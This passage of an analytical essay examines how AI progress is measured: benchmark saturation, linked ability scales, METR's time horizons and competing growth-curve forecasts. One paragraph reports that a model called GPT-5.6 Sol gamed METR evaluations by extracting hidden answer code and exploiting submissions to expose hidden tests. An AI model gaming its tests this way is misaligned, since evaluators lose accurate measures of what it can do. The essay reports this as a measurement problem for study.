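| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

A straight line through early scores would predict the first group reasonably well, overestimate progress in the second and miss the jump in the third. Of the 619 curves in the second and third groups, 241, or about four in ten, took off after stagnating. This figure is rough, because some of the others may have taken off after the data end in 2022. It still suggests that a flat curve alone is poor evidence that progress on a task has ended.

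Ott and colleagues list three reasons why a curve may go flat: the technology stops improving, researchers lose interest in the test, or scores reach the test's ceiling. The curve's shape alone doesn't show which reason applies, and only the last means that systems have little left to gain on the test.

They also avoided human baselines, since most benchmarks don't have a reliable one. Nor did they treat 0% and 100% as natural limits. Guessing gets 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, and wrong labels can put 100% out of reach. Instead they measured each new record as a share of all the progress made so far:

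r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

On MNIST, the 2003 record raised accuracy from 99.44% to 99.6%. If the series runs from 99.3% in 1998 to 99.79% in 2013, that step is 0.16 / 0.49, or about a third of all progress. Adding the later claim of 99.91% shrinks it to about a quarter. Measuring steps as a share of total progress doesn't require a human score, but every new record changes the shares of all earlier steps, and every series ends at 100% even if systems haven't mastered the test.

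The study can't settle whether benchmark lifetimes are shrinking, partly because it excluded benchmarks with too few entries or too short a history. This rule removed tests that nobody used, but also the fastest cases, in which one system solved a benchmark in a single jump or several systems solved it within a year. Ott and colleagues did find that large gains on language tests clustered around 2018 and 2019, the period of GLUE and SuperGLUE, so Kiela's steep curves may partly reflect two years of unusually fast progress.

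Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared 60 language-model benchmarks of different ages. Of those released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The difference is not statistically significant.

The difference is surprisingly small. If every benchmark had the same constant chance of saturating each month, and 42.9% had saturated by an age of at most 24 months, then at least 75% should have saturated after 60 months (1 − 0.571^2.5). The observed share is far lower. One explanation is that new tests saturate faster than old ones did. Another is that tests differ in difficulty, so the easy ones saturate early and the hard ones remain unsaturated for years.

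A third explanation is how Akhtar and colleagues chose their sample. They wanted benchmarks in current use with up-to-date results, and any benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that every good system passes, so many old saturated tests are probably missing from the sample. That would lower the saturated share among the old tests even if lifetimes had not changed. With only 60 benchmarks, I would not put much weight on any one of the three explanations.

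The count of saturated benchmarks also depends on the √n in the standard error. When Akhtar and colleagues used the number of items, n, instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. On a test of 10,000 items where the best system scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the change cuts the saturation index from 0.81 to practically zero, because a two-point gap on a test that large is very unlikely to be luck. The count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 is therefore less informative than the ranking of benchmarks by saturation.

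Across the sample, age and number of test items were most consistently related to saturation. Older tests tended to be more saturated, and larger tests less. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a real benefit. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of a similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as one that had resisted saturation despite long exposure. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

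## Linking short-lived tests into one long series

After Claude Opus 5's result on the first version of ARC-AGI, later systems could gain at most 2.5 percentage points. A score with a maximum eventually levels off, even if ability keeps growing at a constant pace.

Converting scores to log-odds undoes part of the distortion. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal 0 at 50% and have no upper limit. On MNIST, the 0.7% error rate of 1998 becomes 4.95 and the 0.23% of 2012 becomes 6.07. But the conversion can't add information the test lacks. At 9 errors in 10,000, one more correct digit raises the log-odds by 0.12, more than a hundred times as much as at 1,200 errors. If four of the labels are wrong, a reader who identifies every digit correctly still gets only 7.8.

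So researchers need harder tests, but they can't simply add the new scores to the old curve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a forecaster in 2013, who could have estimated speech-recognition scores for 2015 but had no way of knowing that reading comprehension would start improving quickly after 2016. To get one long series, researchers either estimate how hard each test is from the scores of systems that took several of them, or measure how long each task takes a person.

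### Ability minus difficulty

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks together, on one linked scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with newer data and rescaled numbers. (Google DeepMind, whose models are among those on the scale, paid for the study.) The formula is

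score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard items, α is small and scores rise gradually. Exam designers use a similar method, item response theory, on the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

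Suppose two tests both have a slope α of 1. On the easier one, an old model scores 50% and a middle one scores 73%. Since σ(1) = 0.73, the middle model is one unit above the old one. On the harder test, the middle model scores 27% and a new one scores 50%, so the new model is one unit above the middle one. The new model is therefore two units above the old one, although the two never took the same test.

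In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, so each test has two unknowns, α and D. Linking it to the rest takes at least two models whose abilities are already known from other tests. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They kept 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions, but other scores came from outside sources, which often gave different models different prompts and tools.

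The formula does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Each additional unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer on WinoGrande by e, or about 2.7.

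GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives them scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 40% and 66% on a test with the same slope but a difficulty of 2. The same gap in ability appears as 10 percentage points on one test and 26 on the other, a distortion that the linked scale removes.

Linking works less well for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where a large change in a benchmark's estimated difficulty hardly changes the predicted score. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

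### How fast the linked scale rises

Among models that set a record when they came out, ability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The fit uses no release dates, so it does not assume the nearly straight-line rise over time. The straightness still depends on the S-shaped link between ability and score, because a different link would stretch some parts of the ability scale more than others.

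Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, fitting a forecast to early data only and checking it against later data. A line through the record-setting models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. All the models that set records after that date were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Ho and colleagues chose the date because it fell just before these models appeared, making it the hardest one for their method.

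The small error is encouraging, but it comes from one starting date and one year of later results. The researchers also found a break in the trend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A forecaster who extended the slower line from that date would be only 0.34 units too low after one year, but about one unit too low after three, which is nearly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

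The speed-up is 1.95-fold, just under the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set for detecting an acceleration. When they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. The break is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself.

Newer evidence on the index comes from one company, Anthropic, which METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied from the inside in October 2026. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's progress on Epoch's index shows a similar speed-up. If the whole frontier had sped up as much from its 0.69 units a year, it would now gain between 0.9 and 2.1 units a year.

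But that result depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi concedes that, using only public models, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a graph in which even Mythos is not far off the index's earlier trend. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For public models, the rate of 0.69 units a year is better supported than a recent doubling.

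### Whether one number can stand for ability

The linked scale gives each model a single ability, although a model may be good at code and poor at images. Ho and colleagues found such cases by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Overall the single number still predicted scores well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that had more than 40 scores. (R² is the share of the variation in scores that the prediction accounts for.)

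Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether this holds over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to models of December 2025, and used a form of factor analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. If one sum accounts for nearly all of it, a single number describes each model well.

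Only 19 of the models had scores on all five of the main tests. Among those, one general factor accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in tests of people. Much of this could be because later models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each test, the share fell to 77%, still far above chance.

He then split the models by release date, using four tests on which more of them had scores:

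| Period | Models | Variance that the general factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer reads this as a rise and fall, with developers all building larger versions of similar models early in the period and beginning to specialise later. But the last figure comes from four models on four tests, too few for a significance test, as he acknowledges. The drop from 92% to 80% could also be due to the different lengths of the two periods. The earlier one lasted 13 months and the later one only six, so the later models were probably closer in ability. When models differ less, quirks of individual tests make up more of the variance, even if no developer has specialised.

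Two of Krakauer's other arguments are weaker than they look. After removing the general factor, he finds that the remaining correlations between tests are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and concludes that models get worse at one skill as they get better at another. But all five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero. That alone makes the average correlation about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. He also reports that the factor's weights shifted by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the data. Two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.99, so they rank models almost identically.

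The general factor's weights therefore look stable, and its share of the variance may have fallen since early 2024. If a second factor separates step-by-step reasoning from recall, the choice of tests affects how fast Epoch's index rises. Ho and colleagues suspect that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where recent models have improved most.

### Difficulty in human working time

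METR's scale measures a task's difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time skilled people take to complete it. Kwa and colleagues proposed the scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where they timed skilled people on tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

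The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and systems usually finish them much faster. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a system has an even chance on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

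To estimate a horizon, METR has a system attempt each task several times and fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. This is the same formula as for the linked scale, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. METR bases difficulty on how long people take and fits a slope for each system, while Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from the models' scores and fit a slope for each test.

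Take a system with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, using natural logarithms. For a task of four hours, log 60 − log 240 is −1.39. Multiplied by 0.6, that is −0.83, and σ(−0.83) gives a success rate of about 30%. Solving the formula for p = 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 60 × 0.25^1.67 ≈ 6 minutes.

So a system with a one-hour 50% horizon reaches 80% success only on tasks of about six minutes. The slope in this example is realistic, since METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 (a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour) also imply a β of about 0.6. Since both horizons come from the same fitted curve, the 80% figure isn't an independent check on the 50% figure.

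METR then plots log h against each system's release date and fits a straight line through the systems at the frontier. If the line rises by b a year, the horizon doubles every ln 2 / b years. METR (2026) updated the series in January with a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170:

| Systems released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
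| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The periods overlap, so the last row also affects the two above it. The first row barely changed, partly because METR carried over the old values for the oldest systems instead of retesting them. In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth, though the two sets of systems largely overlapped. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A later fit, which Poleg quotes from METR's results file with data to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

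Ho and colleagues compared the two scales and found that ability predicts METR's horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. Their formula converts an ability of C to a horizon of e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. This gives just under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's own January values of 3.5 minutes and just over three and a half hours. Growth on the linked scale converts to a doubling of the horizon every 6.4 months before April 2024 and every 3.3 months after it. Both scales therefore show a similar speed-up in 2024. But they cover many of the same models, so a run of unusually strong releases would affect both.

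### How much METR's modelling choices matter

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had penalised steep curves. A strong system succeeds on most of the suite, so its 50% point lies among the longest tasks, and a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50% too late. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. A note on METR's site then tried other reasonable changes, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time:

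| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for errors in task lengths and leave out public tasks | 5 h 20 min |

The imaginary system in the second row gets a shorter 50% horizon than the real one, even though it does better. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so the real system's few failures there make the fitted curve fall more gradually and cross 50% later. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

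Errors in task lengths matter because METR is likely to have overestimated the length of a task that looks extremely long. According to the note, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody completed a task and a researcher estimated its length instead, the factor is four. Correcting for these overestimates might lower the horizons of the best systems by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

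Public tasks affect the horizon mainly through five long research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often than its predecessor on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and the results are probably legitimate, according to the note. Even so, a handful of tasks changed the horizon by 40%.

These corrections matter less for the trend than for any single system. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 came out 35 months later. The doubling time between the two is 4.7 months if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, and 5.5 months if it is the lowest value in the table. An error that changes all task lengths by the same percentage wouldn't affect the doubling time. But one of the original study's main authors writes in a post for METR that most of the longest tasks lack measured human times, and that if METR has consistently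 misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025.

### Where the long tasks run out

Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. To estimate a system's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the system usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails, but the suite has few tasks that the best systems usually fail.

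The intervals around the estimates have widened. In January, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from about two hours to eight. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite, so it depends on the fitted curve and not on any task the system attempted. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, after two months, but Lee points out that this apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

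When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus objects that the suite still has plenty of headroom at 80% or 95% success. He is right that a stricter success rate moves the measurement back to shorter tasks, of which there are many more. But these tasks add little when METR fits its two-parameter curve, because failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones both affect the same slope parameter.

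GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem in June, when METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

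The effect can be large. Suppose a system with β = 0.6 makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, completing four honestly, failing three and cheating on three. If we treat its success rate on these tasks as a point on its curve, the horizon is 8 hours when cheating counts as failure, 26 hours when we leave out the cheated attempts, and 66 hours when cheating counts as success. More attempts wouldn't bring the three figures together, because each measures something different about the same behaviour.

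In September, METR tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on a handful of tasks. METR (2026) lists five, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. In November, METR published a new version of the time-horizon chart in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. The longer tasks extend the scale, but changing the task suite can also change the trend, as it did in January.

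### How far back the scales reach

METR's series begins with GPT-2 in February 2019. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces the old values, gives GPT-2 a horizon of 2.4 seconds, an early GPT-3 model 8.9 seconds and GPT-3.5 about 36 seconds. METR never tested these models on the new tasks, partly because doing so would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The study author who wrote for METR considers it unimportant whether GPT-2's true horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3. On a line drawn from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon would double every 5.1 months if it started at 0.5 seconds and every 6.1 months if it started at 3. The starting value therefore changes the estimated rate somewhat, but the growth is clear either way.

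Krakauer's data also start with GPT-2. Ho and colleagues anchor their scale to WinoGrande, which dates from 2019, and the systems they discuss are language models. None of these series includes a digit recogniser.

A link between MNIST and WinoGrande could be forced into the formula by giving both tests to a current model that accepts images. But LeNet-5 classified about 99% of MNIST digits correctly in 1998. If a language model did the same, the linked scale would place the two at about the same ability on MNIST, and that score would be its only evidence about LeNet-5, which can only choose between ten digits. A shared scale needs systems that can attempt a common range of tasks, and overlap on one saturated test doesn't provide that.

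Time horizons have the same limitation. METR has found that horizons in visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, so even current systems have no single horizon. Extending the trend backwards also gives absurd results. With a doubling time of 196 days, extrapolating from GPT-2's horizon of 2.4 seconds gives a horizon of about four trillionths of a second in 1998. LeNet-5 could read digits that year, a task that takes a person perhaps half a second.

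Any line drawn from digit recognisers to language models therefore joins tests that no measured scale connects. Roser's chart of training compute plots both kinds of system in the same unit, but it measures the computation used to train them, not what they can do.

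## Choosing between exponential and S-shaped curves

METR's time horizons put language models since 2019 on one scale, but a forecaster still has to choose which curve to fit to them. Within a few years, an exponential curve reaches tasks that take a person a month, while an S-shaped curve through many of the same points can level off at tasks that take a few hours.

### Three growth formulas

In the table below, h is the time horizon and t is the date. The growth rate is the increase in h per unit of time, divided by h.

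| Curve | Horizon at time t | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | h₀ × e^(kt) | k | Stays the same |
| Logistic | L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | k(1 − h/L) | Lengthens |
| Hyperbolic | c / (T − t) | h/c | Halves with every doubling |

Extrapolating with an exponential curve means assuming that the causes of growth will keep multiplying the horizon, h, by the same factor every year. The logistic curve has a ceiling, L, and reaches half of it at its inflection point, m, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, turns the exponential into the logistic by subtracting kh²/L from the exponential's rate of increase, kh. The subtracted term is tiny while h is far below L, but it cancels out nearly all the growth as h approaches L.

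Forecasts of hyperbolic growth assume that progress speeds up further progress, for example because better AI systems accelerate the research that produces the next ones. If the horizon is one hour at 16 months before date T, it is two hours at 8 months before T, four hours at 4 months before, and infinite at T. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The formula has to fail before T, but until then it could fit better than an exponential.

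Ord also shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each pass through the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If building each new system always takes at least a month, for example, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Other curves lie between the exponential and the hyperbola, such as one on which the logarithm of h grows exponentially.

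Hyperbolas have misled forecasters before. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and it predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites this forecast and notes that the population was still finite a month before that date.

### How close the curves are at first

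Long before its inflection point, a logistic curve almost coincides with the exponential L × e^(k(t − m)). Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives

1 / (1 + e^(k(t − m))).

Three doublings before the inflection point, e^(k(t − m)) is 1/8, so the ratio is 8/9 and the logistic curve is about 11% lower.

| Doublings before the inflection point | Logistic below exponential by | Ceiling as a multiple of the current level |
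|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 33 |
| 3 | 11% | 9 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 |
| 1 | 33% | 3 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 |

To tell whether the ceiling is nine or a hundred times the current level, a forecaster has to distinguish an 11% gap between the exponential and S-shaped curves from a 1% gap. METR's measurements are much too rough for this. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Eleven percent of that horizon is only 32 minutes. The same post says there are only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the frontier moved during 2025.

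Fitting many models at once averages out some of the noise. But the exponential's growth rate is a free parameter, and lowering it slightly can close much of the gap.

Ceilings remain hard to estimate even when the data are cleaner. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fits curves to how many steps ahead small language models learned to reason without writing them down. For the two models furthest from saturation, the data gave a firm lower limit for the ceiling but only an imprecise upper one. One model had reached about 57% of its fitted ceiling, yet the errors of a power law, which has no ceiling, still overlapped with those of the curve that levels off.

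### A logistic fit with its inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. METR's original study had considered a logistic curve and put its inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to 15 models that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

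Five curves were compared by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between fitted and measured horizons. Three come from a model that treats a system's horizon as the product of its base ability and its reasoning ability.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Horizons | 27.37 |
| Two-part model with logistic curves | Successes and failures on tasks | 203.69 |
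| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves) | Successes and failures on tasks | 511.80 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,874.67 |

If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of the errors suggests, the logistic curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. The logistic curve is the only one of the five that was chosen to minimise this error, which may partly explain the gap.

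Minimizing squared error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-2's measured horizon is 2.4 seconds, so a curve that put it at one minute would be wrong by a factor of 25 but would add less than 1 to the sum of squares. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of 25 counts the same in 2019 as in 2025.

The two-part model with exponentials, in the last row of the table, becomes a single exponential if the reasoning part shrinks to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. But its error is more than eight times as large. The differences in the table must therefore come partly from the fitting procedures, not just the shapes of the curves.

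Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They evaluated every curve on the same data they used to fit it, and they call the comparison unfair because the procedures optimise different things. The curves also differ in their number of parameters. METR's exponential has two, the single logistic has three, and the two-part model with logistic curves has six. They say they aim to offer a plausible alternative and to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

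The doubling time of a logistic curve can only lengthen, but the doubling time in METR's data has shortened. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's intervals for it as 162 to 223 days since 2019 and 107 to 161 days since 2023. Growth may still have slowed in the last few months of the data, but a single logistic curve cannot describe both the speed-up and any such slowdown.

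### Testing the fit on later models

The paper does not state the logistic curve's ceiling, but we can estimate it because the curve reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of about 1.5 hours in April 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 2.3 hours that August. The curve passes within minutes of most models, so in June it was probably between those two values. Doubling them gives a ceiling between about 3 and 4.6 hours.

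Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, within days of the last model in the fit. METR used its original tasks for models up to that month, so the results can be compared directly. In December, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is above the whole range of possible ceilings. The interval around that estimate is so wide that this was only weak evidence that the fit was wrong.

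METR measured later models on its new suite of tasks, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it between 4.7 and 7.1 hours. This conversion is crude because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were shorter on the new tasks.

- Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, although METR's least favourable assumptions lower it to 5 hours 20 minutes.
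- Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, in the range that METR considers unreliable.

METR's lower bound for Mythos's horizon is more than twice the highest of these ceilings, so the single logistic curve failed within months. The exponential also predicted too little. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new tasks and doubling every seven months, it gives about 6.5 hours for February 2026, roughly half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6.

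### Breakthroughs and staggered S-curves

The two-part model is a different claim, and it has survived better. Its formula is

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r),

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and both follow logistic curves over time. The reasoning part counts only for reasoning models. Since the two parts multiply, fast progress in one can hide a slowdown in the other. Ge and colleagues estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and that reasoning ability would pass its own on 6 June 2026.

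This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Opus 4.6 and Mythos came too early to test the predicted plateau, though they suggest the forecast was too low even before it. METR's November update shows continued exponential growth, which is evidence against the plateau, but the update covers only the plateau's first few months.

To show that staggered S-curves can look exponential, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart:

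f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

Before time 0, the product grows like e^(kx). Between the first inflection point and the last, it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), and after the last it stays between 1/4 and 1.

The middle phase is only roughly exponential, because the growth rate of that expression, k − x/α, falls steadily. With four curves, the growth rate starts at about 4, drops to about 3 after the first inflection point, then to 2 and 1, and ends near zero. As the rate falls from 4 to 1, the doubling time quadruples from 0.17 to 0.69 units of time, whereas in METR's data it has become shorter. S-curves can produce steady or accelerating growth only if new ones join after the start. The fitted model allows for this, since reasoning begins to count only with the first reasoning model, but the theorem does not, because all k curves are present from the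 beginning.

Decent evidence suggests that reasoning models changed the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtested eight curves on growing windows of early data. On three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizons and Epoch's own index, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

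The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives systems five attempts at writing code without outside tools. That may be because developers have not trained systems for such conditions, or because only about a year of data predates reasoning models.

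None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off, so the study doesn't test for a plateau. It does support the idea that a single innovation produced much of the recent speed. Anyone who extends the exponential is then assuming that the gains from reasoning will last, or that another innovation of similar size will arrive before they run out. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology, since no one can answer it from the fitted curve.

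### Other curves through the same data

A fairer comparison would fit every shape in the same way. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does this with a single statistical model of abilities and task difficulties, in which only the path of ability over time changes. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The four paths predicted task results left out of the fit almost equally well, but their average forecasts for 50% horizons of one month and 125 years of human work are far apart:

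| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The logistic curve's large advantage in Ge and colleagues' table disappears when all the curves go through the same procedure. A commenter from METR objected that the analysis had used only recent models, and guessed that data back to GPT-2 would favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Repeating the analysis with the older models still left the four curves nearly tied. All four fit poorly around a visible kink in the data at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smooth curve of any shape may be the wrong description if progress comes in steps.

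Whether growth levels off also depends on the unit of measurement. The single logistic curve puts a ceiling on minutes, whereas the levelling-off path in this analysis puts one on ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the nearly straight line of Epoch's index and the steep exponential of METR's horizons are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

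Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that even the logarithm of task length is an uneven measure of difficulty. They let the data determine how hard tasks of each length were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of length. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

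Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes a recent slowdown in ability less likely. Frontier models crossed the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025. If the horizon kept doubling at the same pace afterwards, ability must have risen faster than before.

### The case for hyperbolic growth

Some analysts think the exponential is too slow. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares each system with the people who attempted METR's tasks instead of with a fixed success rate of 50%, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. The human-relative horizon is the task length below which the system succeeds more often than people do. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours. Over the period studied, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon.

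Let h and β be the 50% horizon and slope of the system's success curve, and h′ and β′ those of the human one. The curves cross at a task length of

h × (h/h′)^(β′/(β − β′)).

If the system has the longer 50% horizon but the steeper curve, people do better on tasks longer than the point where the two curves cross. As the system's slope falls towards the human one, the exponent grows without limit and the crossing point goes to infinity. An infinite crossing point only means that the system beats these people at every length. The crossing point could become infinite at a finite date, which is why a hyperbola is a natural curve for this measure.

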